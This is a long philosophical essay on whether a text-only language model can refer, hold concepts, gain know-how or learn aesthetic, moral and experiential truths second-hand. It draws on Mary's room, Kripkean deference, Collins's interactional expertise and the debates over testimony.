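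We could instead say that people master "red" if they can recognize an experience of red when they have one. This does not require any past experience. But a surgeon could rewire Mary's brain while she is still in the room, so that the word "red" would come to her the moment she saw a tomato. She would then have the ability without having used it, and she would presumably still wonder how red looks. We could rule this case out by adding that she must have seen red or be able to imagine it. The definition would then give the result that Alter wants, but only by requiring the experience or a close substitute for it.

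Ball thinks that mastery of a concept, like mastery of the piano, is a mixture of many things. One pianist has fast fingers but plays woodenly, while another improvises brilliantly but cannot read music. Saying that Mary lacks mastery therefore leaves open whether she is missing a fact, an ability or acquaintance. Grzankowski and Tye choose acquaintance, although Tye denies that there are phenomenal concepts. On their view, Mary knows what it is like to see red only if her knowledge of truths is suitably related to her acquaintance with red, so she still needs acquaintance even if she has the concept by deference.

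### Do a language model's words refer?

Mary speaks English, but some philosophers deny that a language model is a speaker at all. Mandelkern and Linzen begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing, while Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend, has said something false. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference. They argue that the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

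Now suppose a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces it. A sceptic will say that the model has received only forms, and that forms alone do not determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms have a history that connects them to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history. They distinguish the question of whether a model's words refer from Bender and Koller's question, which was whether a system could *learn* the relation between words and things.

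Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He eventually learns to write messages competently, and most people would presumably say that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, but weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and we readily assume that he means something by what he writes. Mandelkern and Linzen say that they have no decisive argument that a model belongs to the community.

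Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model cannot join the chain of speakers who pass on a name. They point out that Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may need some such intention, provided a young child could have it. They leave open whether models have this intention, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models lack it.

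Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she is talking about cricket equipment. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention must help to settle what "bat" means. They argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in either sense and has learned only to predict tokens, so nothing inside it could settle which sense the word has. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the output, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning".

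The point about vectors holds only for the start of the process. As a model processes a sentence, each layer combines the state for "bat" with information from the surrounding words, so the state becomes different in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), there is strong evidence that models' internal states encode information about the meaning of their inputs as well as the grammar. This undermines one reason for thinking that models couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't show that they do.

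Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and outputs. They use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The argument is weaker against Mandelkern and Linzen, because an externalist expects the words of two identical models to refer to different things if the models were trained on texts with different histories. Putnam made a similar point about people by imagining a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water", but their words referred to different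 liquids.

Some defenders of models avoid the question of reference and say that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Their best case is "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, outputting a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, without meaning "and". This is close to Newman's objection that a pattern alone does not determine what it is a pattern of.

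A third proposal traces reference to the people who built the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Steffen Koch's view that models inherit the reference of names through Kripke's chains. It argues that training uses people's sentences only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, whatever the books say. But when a thermostat displays "70.3 F", the display can be true even though the thermostat intends nothing, because its designers meant it to show the temperature. ChatGPT's designers likewise meant it to answer questions truly, so its answers can be true or false.

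The paper supports this with the example of a bank's automatic e-mails. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and each message to "Samuel" is about one of them although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. But the father had filled in a form and meant himself by "Samuel", and no designer of a language model did anything comparable for Peano. It was the people who wrote about Peano who had him in mind, so even this proposal has to rely on their use of the name. The paper accepts that a model's meaning depends on human writing, and that an accidental duplicate not trained on such writing would mean nothing. The designers' intentions may explain why a true answer counts as a success, but they do not explain why the answer is about Peano.

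Whether models' words refer therefore depends largely on what an intention to defer requires. Current models may well lack such an intention if it requires consciousness or a sense of belonging to a community. They are good candidates for having one if all it requires is an internal state that keeps a word in line with other people's use, since they are trained to do that.

### What deference would give a model for "red" and "pain"

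If deference works for a text-only model, its word "red" refers to red and its word "pain" refers to pain. Harnad would then be wrong that the model talks about nothing. When it writes that a burn hurts more than a tickle, it writes something true about burns that a reader could learn from it. If the model also has thoughts, on Ball's view it could have the same concepts as the people whose writing it learned from. This would support the third premise of the second-hand argument, both for concepts and for truths.

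It would still not let the model understand pain as someone who has been hurt does. At best the model would know truths about pain the way Joe knows that water is H₂O. In one way it would be worse off than Joe or Putnam, who could fall back on words they understood better. Putnam deferred about "elm", but he had seen trees, bark and leaves. A text-only model would have to defer about every word for something people see or feel.

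Ball leaves open that all or nearly all concepts may be deferential. But even if any concept can be held deferentially, one thinker may not be able to hold all of them that way at once. Burge's patient counted as thinking about arthritis partly because he used the word well in general. A model can meet that condition only through the sentences it produces and the inferences it draws. Mandelkern and Linzen expect models to do this well, since models learn the connections between words. If sentences and inferences are enough, a model can defer about everything, but if some contact with the things themselves is also necessary, it cannot defer at all.

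Deference also requires people who can settle what a word applies to. Botanists do this for "elm", and people who have felt pain presumably have a similar role for "pain". *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's use of words changes once models' outputs re-enter it. If future models learned mostly from text produced by earlier models, "pain" could still refer to pain on Kripke's picture, because the chain would still lead back to people who had felt it. But if "pain" began to drift towards nausea in that text, fewer of those passing the word on could notice from their own experience.

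## Talking about a skill without having it: the sociologist among the physicists

A patient can rely on his doctor for the meaning of "arthritis", but nobody can ride a bicycle by relying on someone else who knows how. Gomes and Shyam concede that a language model does not know how to ride one. How much this matters depends on what knowing how to do something consists of, and on how well a person can understand a practice without taking part in it.

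### Knowing how and knowing that

In the 1940s, above all in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between knowing *how* and knowing *that*. Someone who knows that bicycles have two wheels knows a truth, while someone who knows how to ride one has a skill. Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first thinking of a truth and then applying it. People can also do this thinking well or badly, as when a chess player remembers a good maxim at the wrong moment. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that act would require another, and so on, and the player would never move a piece. Ryle concluded that a skill is a disposition to act well in many circumstances, not a store of truths. Lewis relied on much the same distinction when he argued that Mary gains abilities but no information.

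Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used the bicycle to show how little the truths may help. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright. In 1958 Polanyi stated the rule behind this: for a given lean, the curve must be tighter the slower the bicycle is going, in inverse proportion to the square of the speed. If θ is the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the radius of the curve that balances the lean is

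r = v² / (g tan θ)

A cyclist who leans 5 degrees at 4 metres per second has to steer a curve with a radius of about 19 metres to stay balanced. At half that speed, the radius has to be less than 5 metres. Most cyclists have never seen the formula behind these figures. Someone who learned it from a manual would still fall off, because nobody can do the calculation in time and because, as Polanyi noted, the rule leaves out other things that matter in practice.

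Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended this view in their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, starting from grammar. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle". Knowing where to find one means knowing, of some place, that she can find a bicycle there. They argue that knowing how to ride one likewise means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. They reply to Ryle that people can act on what they know without first thinking about it, as when they turn a knob to open a door.

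Stanley and Williamson anticipated an obvious objection. Suppose Hannah cannot ride, and a friend points to a passing cyclist and says, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." If the friend is right, Hannah now knows that the cyclist's way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to do it. They reply that to know how, she must also think of this way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do rather than watch. The difference resembles that between thinking about a man in a mirror and realising that you are that man. They accept that thinking of an action in this practical way involves complex dispositions.

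On either view, then, a reader of the manual lacks something. For Ryle it is a skill that no list of truths could supply, while for Stanley and Williamson the reader may have the relevant truth but cannot think of it in the practical way. Stanley and Williamson's view is close to the view that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. It has the same weakness, because it is hard to say what the practical way of thinking is except by pointing to people who have the skill.

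Intellectualism separates know-how from the physical ability to act. Stanley and Williamson hold that a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. So a text-only model's lack of arms would not prove that it doesn't know how to play the piano, but the pianist, unlike the model, got her practical grasp of the music at a keyboard.

### Fluency without practice

Some people fall between the reader of a manual and the rider. They cannot do a thing themselves but can discuss it with those who can. The sociologist Harry Collins became one of them. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years at the conferences, laboratories and dinner tables of physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he found that he could talk physics with them much as they talked to one another.

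In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice, which a person can gain through talk alone. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. People who manage technical projects or coach sports they never played also rely on interactional expertise. Collins had claimed in 2004 that someone could learn to say everything there is to say about riding a bicycle without ever riding one.

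Collins and Evans agree that conversation cannot teach someone to do the work, but they say it can teach an understanding of the work that is as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that, in principle, no test conducted entirely in language could distinguish a person who has only talked about the work from one who has done it. They call this a bold conjecture and admit they did not really believe it when they began testing it on blind people.

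An argument from 2000 illustrates the fluency they mean. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already shown that noise would not prevent the planned 4-kilometre detectors from working, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which increases the amount of light in the instrument and which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the change might bring new noise, though only technical rather than fundamental noise. Collins had taken his general argument from a dissenting LIGO physicist, but he had to find the right question himself while Barish was talking. He also accepted that nothing depended on his opinion, because Barish, not he, had to build the machine.

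### The imitation games

Collins tested his fluency with a version of the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge from a certain group puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The pretender passes if the judges cannot tell which is which.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the first gravitational-wave game, in which a physicist set seven questions. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them, and nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven of the specialists could not tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. The organisers had made Collins's task easier by banning mathematical and personal questions and by removing obvious signs of style. These restrictions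 are reasonable if the aim is to test understanding in words, but they exclude much of physicists' daily work.

Collins took a harder test in 2015, after about ten years of less frequent contact with the field. This time there were eight questions. One asked how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. (More light reduces the noise at high frequencies but disturbs the mirrors more at low ones.) The other participants were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The average totals were:

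| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers, who had degrees in physics and had heard talks on gravitational waves for years. The social scientists with no knowledge of the field could hardly tell anyone apart. The numbers are small, and Collins was both a player and the organiser. Collins also reports that, against this pattern, one physicist from another university gave the specialists 25 and him only 19, about the same as the astronomers. He found this puzzling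 and wondered whether style had played a part.

The high marks Collins gave himself led him to a mistake. One question was what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He answered that moving air changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he thought the physicists had got it wrong. But his answer was ten years out of date. Specialists had since decided that small waves in the ground were the more serious problem, and he had not been there to hear about it. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise is parasitic, in that it decays or becomes distorted unless the talker stays in contact with people who do the work. A language model whose training ended some time ago has the same problem until someone gives it newer text.

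Collins and his colleagues also had colour-blind people pose as people with full colour vision. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, so they should be able to talk about it fluently even though they can't see all the distinctions. For comparison, the researchers ran games about perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, which few people spend much time hearing others discuss. In line with the general prediction, judges could not tell people with long exposure to a group's language from its members, but they could pick out people without that exposure.

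This is good evidence that talk can make up for a gap in experience. It is weaker evidence about a learner with no experience, because most colour-blind people see some colours, usually including blue and yellow. Like Mary with her greys, they already know what it is for two things to look alike or different, and in Cath's terms they can reach the silver standard. Blind people posing as sighted are a harder case, and Collins reports that they did much better than sighted people posing as blind, who had spent little time talking with blind people.

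### How much of a body a speaker needs

From 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that let them move around and experience the world as people do. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Madeleine was about sixty, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, and she knew books only from other people reading to her. Yet she spoke fluently and was unusually well read.

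In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argues that Dreyfus was right that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but that Lenat was right about Madeleine, because an individual can learn that language without having such a body. He adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Lions' knees do not bend as ours do, so a community of talking lions would have no word quite like "chair". But a single lion cub with the capacity for language, brought up among people, could learn to talk about chairs as they do. Likewise, there could be no language of tennis unless some people could play tennis, but not everyone who speaks it has to play.

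If the lion cub could be a language model, this would be almost exactly the second-hand argument.

Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body. According to Collins, they said that it had a front and a back, which she could build on. Collins answered that the interesting point was how little body she had needed. Both sides therefore accept that she had a body but disagree about how much it contributed.

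Sacks's account gives Dreyfus and Selinger more support than the mention of a front and back suggests. He found that Madeleine's hands could feel touch, pain and temperature, but she lacked practice in using them. When her nurses left her food slightly out of reach one day, she reached out and grabbed a bagel, and she later learned to model heads and figures in clay. So for sixty years she had felt warmth, hunger and other people's hands, and she could connect these feelings with what people said to her. Her case shows that someone can talk well about actions she has never performed, but it does not show that a speaker needs no sensation.

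Collins and Evans also call Sacks's report unreliable for their purpose, because he was not studying this question. They now think the strong interactional hypothesis needs changing, since some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. Collins (2020) restates the claim in *Interactional Imogen* but restricts it to "a competent human". That includes Madeleine and the colour-blind players but not a text-only model.

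Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject the idea that language can be separated from bodies in this way. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which regards language as something people do together, with gestures, tones, pauses and things left unsaid. In their view, the simplest real use of language is more like an adult playing with a baby than like a machine producing grammatical sentences. They argue that text data cannot capture all of this, so the second-hand argument would fail at its first two premises. Writing does leave out tone and gesture, but the players and markers in the gravitational-wave games exchanged only writing, and the specialists could still tell an astronomer from one of their own. Writing can evidently *display* a good deal of practical understanding, but the games don't show whether a reader could *acquire* it from writing,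 because Collins had acquired his in conversation.

### From conversation to text

Collins has since written about language models directly, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024). He maintains that in some senses "language contains practice". He thinks that models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI, and that the power of language removes much of the need for robots. These views strongly favour the second-hand argument.

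Collins objects that a model learns from a body of text rather than by growing up in a society. A child first learns from a few trusted people who use the same words for the same things every day, which gives it a sense of truth before it meets the wider world's lies and disagreements. A model gets everything at once. Collins imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and gets the whole internet instead of a family. Even with human consciousness, he argues, this baby would not form a stable picture of the world. In *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*, Collins, Thorne and colleagues (2026) sort models' failures into 13 kinds and likewise trace them to where models get their information.

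So Collins thinks language models fall short because they take no part in experts' conversations, not because they lack a body. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from physics. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked their standard method. It looked professional, and its author was a professor of physics, yet they all decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style seemed wrong. Physicists learn to make such judgments largely by talking to one another. Collins had met a similar case in 1996, when a well-known physicist published a paper that everyone else in the field ignored. Twenty years later, the software that screens submissions to a major physics archive found nothing unusual about it.

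In another of their cases, scientists who tried to build an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams usually stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. People in contact with a successful laboratory copied its custom of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which happened to keep one wire short. Scientists did not commonly know until later that a long wire spoils the electrical pulse. At first, then, a reader of the published literature could not have built the laser, and some people who could build it did not know why their design worked.

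Both examples show that writing lags behind practice. But the explanation of the laser and the story of the ignored paper are now in print, partly because Collins wrote them down, so a model can learn from them. Collins and Thorne say that new unwritten knowledge will keep appearing, which seems right, but recordings of physicists' conversations could capture some of it. They can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from their talk, as Collins did. They add that it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, but Collins passed the test without one.

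Like Mary and Russell's readers of history, however, Collins had ordinary experience to draw on. His success shows that conversation can give someone with that experience a specialist's understanding, but it doesn't show that language would be enough for a learner without it.

The same case counts against the second-hand argument for know-how. Collins spent years talking with the best people in the field, who answered his questions and corrected his mistakes, and he still could not do their calculations or build their apparatus. If those conversations did not give him the skills, there is little reason to expect reading alone to give them to anyone else.

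Reading might still make a skill easier to acquire. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, accepts that text-only models lack bodily know-how, but says that brief further training can adapt what they have learned to controlling a body. He infers that for these systems the gulf between knowing that and knowing how is not very wide. He cites no experiment for the claim about control, and robots built since then support it only in part. In March 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics model could learn some new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. But the model had already trained on thousands of hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and it was built on a system that had learned from images as well as text. A month earlier, the robotics company Figure had used about 500 hours of such recordings for its Helix model,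 which also started from a system trained on images and text. The earlier training presumably greatly reduced the practice these robots needed, but the results don't show how much of that reduction came from text. In both cases, people also had to supply the movements.

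## The painting never seen and the verdict taken on trust: where testimony falls short

Nobody expects to be able to ride a bicycle after hearing someone explain how. It is more surprising that people hesitate to take someone's word that a painting is graceful or that eating meat is wrong. These look like truths, and people readily accept most truths from others, such as that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal or that the bus stop is on Main Street. If testimony cannot pass on truths about beauty and morality, the second-hand argument fails for some truths as well as for skills.

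Philosophers usually discuss *pure* testimony, in which a speaker makes a claim but gives no reasons for it. Optimists about a subject hold that people can properly form beliefs about it on the basis of such testimony, and pessimists deny this. The dispute has arisen over beauty, morality and what experiences are like.

### A critic says that a painting is graceful

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that if a man does not find a building or a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not make him agree. Richard Wollheim later stated the idea as the acquaintance principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) quotes. He held that judgements of aesthetic value, unlike moral ones, "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can pass them to another only "within very narrow limits". Acquaintance here means having seen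 or heard the work for oneself, a looser notion than Russell's.

Taken literally, the principle is too strict. A good photograph can show some of a painting's grace to people who have never stood in front of the canvas. Errol Lord therefore suggests that people need acquaintance with the particular quality, such as the grace of this painting, and that a reproduction can provide it. Someone who has only read the critic's verdict still lacks that acquaintance.

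*How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (Hopkins, 2011) distinguishes two views that a pessimist might hold. According to unavailability, the critic's word cannot give a listener the knowledge that the painting is graceful. According to unusability, it can, but the listener ought not to form the belief on that basis.

Unavailability is hard to defend. If there are no truths about beauty for a critic to pass on, looking at the painting would not yield any either. Disagreement among critics, if it shows that they are unreliable, gives viewers equal reason to distrust their own eyes. Ordinary inductive reasoning can also support trusting testimony. If a friend has called thirty films excellent and all thirty were, that is reason to believe the friend about the next one. Hopkins concludes that if anyone has aesthetic knowledge, testimony can make it available under good enough conditions.

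He finds unusability more promising, though he doesn't endorse it. He models it on how experts treat each other's conclusions. A historian may be quite sure that a colleague's conclusion is right, and may even think the colleague is the better historian, yet not adopt it until she has worked through the reasoning herself. She has enough evidence, but she thinks it is her job to settle such questions.

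Hopkins considers two rules that might govern beliefs about beauty. One is Wollheim's principle, read as a rule about which beliefs people have a right to form. The other requires people to grasp what makes the object beautiful, such as a pot's shape and colouring. A belief could satisfy the second rule without satisfying the first if there were laws of taste, such as a law that every pot of a certain shape is beautiful. A reader who learned the shape from a description could then work out that the pot was beautiful and why. That might satisfy the second rule but not Wollheim's, because the reader still has not seen the pot. Followers of Frank Sibley doubt that such laws exist. If they are right, even a complete description of a painting's lines and colours would not let a reader deduce that it is graceful.

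### What optimists say about beauty

Optimists point out that people often rely on others' taste, as when they spend money and a whole evening on a film that friends have praised. Hopkins replies that the rule lapses when someone can neither judge for themselves nor suspend judgement. A filmgoer cannot see every film before choosing one, and choosing at random is risky, so the friend's word is the best guide available. Once the filmgoer has seen the film, the rule applies again. If they are still undecided about it, Hopkins thinks the friend's opinion should count for nothing. But Brian Laetz uses the same situation to support the optimists, since people with mixed feelings about a work do consult others before making up their minds. Laetz also mentions that most people see little wrong with relying on reports of lost works from those who knew them.

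Pessimists have better evidence in the way people talk. "*Guernica* is harrowing" sounds wrong from someone who has never seen Picasso's painting, while "according to a friend, it is harrowing" sounds fine. The optimist Jon Robson explains this by saying that the bare remark misleads listeners about where the speaker's opinion came from. But speakers can usually cancel a misleading suggestion. For example, someone who says Jill has four cars can add that she may have more. Adding "but I haven't seen it" to the remark about *Guernica* only makes it odder. Optimists have other explanations, but none has won general agreement.

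Another pessimist argument is that nobody fully understands "this painting is graceful" without seeing the painting, because each graceful thing is graceful in its own way. Malcolm Budd replies that understanding "the door is green" may require having seen something green, but not the exact green of that door. Likewise, a general grasp of gracefulness is enough to understand the claim about the painting. This seems right for people, who have all seen graceful things. It is less helpful to anyone defending the second-hand argument, because it leaves in place the requirement that the listener have seen something graceful.

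Both sides agree that testimony does not supply the pleasure of looking. Aaron Meskin, an optimist, says it may never provide aesthetic experience or appreciation. C. Thi Nguyen, who leans towards pessimism, thinks people engage with art mainly for the sake of working out their own judgements, so that adopting a critic's verdict is like a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. But this complaint does not imply that the critic's verdict is false or that the reader fails to learn it.

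### A friend says that eating meat is wrong

Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) introduces the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Many readers feel that she has done something odd.

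Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, does not say that Eleanor lacks knowledge. If the friend is right and reliable, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong. What she lacks is moral understanding, a grasp of *why* it is wrong. Hills defines this partly through a set of abilities. Let p be the moral claim and q the reason for it, perhaps that farming causes animals great suffering for a small human benefit. Let p′ and q′ be a similar claim and reason, about eggs from caged hens, for example. People who understand why p believe both p and that q is the reason for it, and in suitable circumstances they can:

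- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
- conclude from q′ that p′ is true, or probably true;
- give q as the explanation when they learn that p;
- give q′ as the explanation when they learn that p′.

The items about p′ require more than repeating what the friend said. Eleanor could learn from her friend that eating meat is wrong, and why, and still have no idea what to think about the hens. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how in this respect, since people usually acquire it through practice.

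Hills argues that moral understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly and because it affects whether they deserve credit for acting rightly. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone said to do so acts rightly, but not for the reasons that make it right, such as fairness to the customer. Even so, Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to rely on moral testimony. She compares them to people who drink too much. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but some people who try to do the same will fail and had better not start.

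Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral testimony has any special defect. People ask for moral advice all the time. She describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They know their own interests may bias them, so they ask a friend and accept the answer. Further reflection could make things worse, because they might argue themselves out of that answer. Others seek advice because the adviser has had more practice, just as a junior doctor asks a senior one to read an X-ray.

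In Sliwa's view, when taking moral advice on trust seems disturbing, something else is wrong. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he needs to ask. Some people want advice only so that they can blame the adviser later. Eleanor's mistake is to trust one friend on a question that divides thoughtful people, when another equally reliable friend might have said the opposite. People can make the same mistake on questions that aren't moral, as the owner of a possible Monet would by picking one of several disagreeing experts to believe.

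Sliwa also argues that testimony can contribute to understanding. A friend can say that a remark is wrong *because* it is cruel, and students learn to understand physics partly from textbooks and lectures. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) concedes more to Hills, accepting that testimony yields knowledge at best. It adds that this limit makes testimony less than ideal but does not show that people would understand more if they ignored it.

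Sliwa seems right that relying on a moral adviser is often sensible, and Hills seems right that a bare verdict does not teach anyone to judge the next case. These claims are compatible, and they have limited bearing on books because people who write about eating meat seldom give only a verdict. They also give reasons, answer objections and compare cases, which a reader could use to develop the abilities on Hills's list.

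### A mother describes childbirth

Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, asks whether people can learn what giving birth is like by reading someone's birth story. Many philosophers would say no, for the reasons Lewis gave about Vegemite. Yet many people write and read such accounts. Cath mentions a collection of 148 first-person reports of experiences that include giving birth and being bitten by a shark. He also discusses *What It Is Like to Go to War* by Karl Marlantes, a veteran who hoped his readers would include the politicians who send young people to fight.

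Cath explains the conflict by starting from grammar, much as Stanley and Williamson did with knowing how. To know what giving birth is like, a reader must know, of some way of feeling, that giving birth feels that way. Testimony can give readers truths of this form, but knowing one is not always enough for what people ordinarily call knowing what an experience is like. Mary, still in her room, could point at a scan of the brain of someone looking at a tomato and learn that *that* is how seeing red feels. Most people would say that she doesn't know what it is like, because her idea of the feeling doesn't come from her own experience.

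In Cath's terms, Mary has only bronze-standard knowledge, while a woman who has given birth has gold-standard knowledge of childbirth. A man who has passed a kidney stone might reach silver, which rests on a similar experience, if a mother told him which parts of his pain resembled hers. Cath therefore thinks stories can give people more than bare truths, provided those people have had suitable experiences for the stories to draw on.

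He takes the mechanism from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In Walton's example, Emily knows that Oscar is exploring a cave and imagines herself in his place until she starts to panic. She can then use her own panic as a sample and think that Oscar feels like *this*. A successful birth story works in a similar way. Readers supply the feeling themselves, and they learn from the words which of their feelings to use as a sample and how to adjust it.

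Cath adds that how well people know what an experience is like depends on how many truths they know about it and on the quality of their access to those truths. If two scholars have both studied the guilt and shame that soldiers feel, and only one has also studied their comradeship and elation, she knows more about what war is like. A veteran who knew the same truths as she does would know what war is like better than she does, because he could draw on his memories. A text-only model that has read thousands of birth stories could know more truths about childbirth than any single mother does, including many about births unlike hers, but without experiences its access to them would still be bronze.

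### Building an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones

The silver standard depends on how far people can stretch the experiences they already have. In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) uses the term imaginative scaffolding for adding to, subtracting from or modifying past experiences to imagine new ones. A shopper who has just painted her living room golden brown imagines each sofa in the shop against the new walls. A hiker who knows other desert trails and has seen pictures of an oasis can imagine walking to one.

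Kind takes the idea of adding, subtracting and modifying from Thomas Nagel, who used it to explain what imagination cannot do. Nagel said that he could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. He would learn only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, but he wanted to know what it is like for a bat.

L. A. Paul is mainly concerned with how anyone can rationally choose an experience without knowing beforehand what it will be like. She thinks imagination fails for every fundamentally new kind of experience. One of her examples is the first taste of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find repulsive. An unusually sweet strawberry does not count, because most people have tasted strawberries before.

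Kind replies that it is hard to say what makes a kind of experience new. Mountaineers often say that climbing Everest changed their lives in ways they could not have foreseen. But a climber might already have been up Kilimanjaro, spent weeks on hard trails, used ice axes, crampons and oxygen masks, made dangerous climbs and pushed herself to the limit. Everest would be a new kind of experience for her only if "climbing Everest" counts as its own kind, and by that standard tasting this particular strawberry would also be a new kind of experience.

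The example shows that a well-prepared person may be able to imagine some experiences that are reputed to be unimaginable. It does not show the same for durian, and still less for a first colour, because the climber has so much to build on. Kind goes further and thinks that people who are unusually good at imagining can sometimes gain access to experiences radically different from any they have had. *Learning to Imagine* (Kind, 2022) treats imagining as a skill that varies from person to person and can improve with training.

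So scaffolding requires a listener to have some experiences to start from, guidance on how to change them, and the skill to do it. Words are well suited to giving the guidance. A listener who is told that durian tastes like custard with onions, and who knows both tastes, can try to combine them in imagination, though only tasting the fruit will show how close the result came. A listener who had never tasted anything could follow the sentence perfectly well but would have no tastes to combine.

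A text-only model has internal states that it can add and subtract. In the experiment with capital cities that Williams describes, adding one vector turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". A model might combine its states for "custard" and "onion" in a similar way, and the result might help it predict what people write about durian. Combining them would amount to imagining the taste only if the states for "custard" and "onion" were already something like tastes.

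### One explanation for all three cases

Faulkner argues that pessimism about testimony on beauty, morality and experience has a single source. When a physicist tells a layperson that E = mc², the layperson can come to know it by trusting her, even without understanding the proof. Faulkner thinks this works because the physicist, or a colleague she could refer the layperson to, could in principle set out grounds that would let the layperson know it first-hand. He holds that knowledge can pass from one person to another by trust alone only when someone could provide such grounds.

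In Faulkner's view, knowledge of what an experience is like cannot meet the condition because its grounds are accessible only from the point of view of the person having the experience. When a mother describes her pain, she turns those grounds into facts that anyone could state, and what made her knowledge special is lost. Listeners can still treat her words as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash as a sign of measles. They may then know that what she says is true, but they do not inherit her knowledge.

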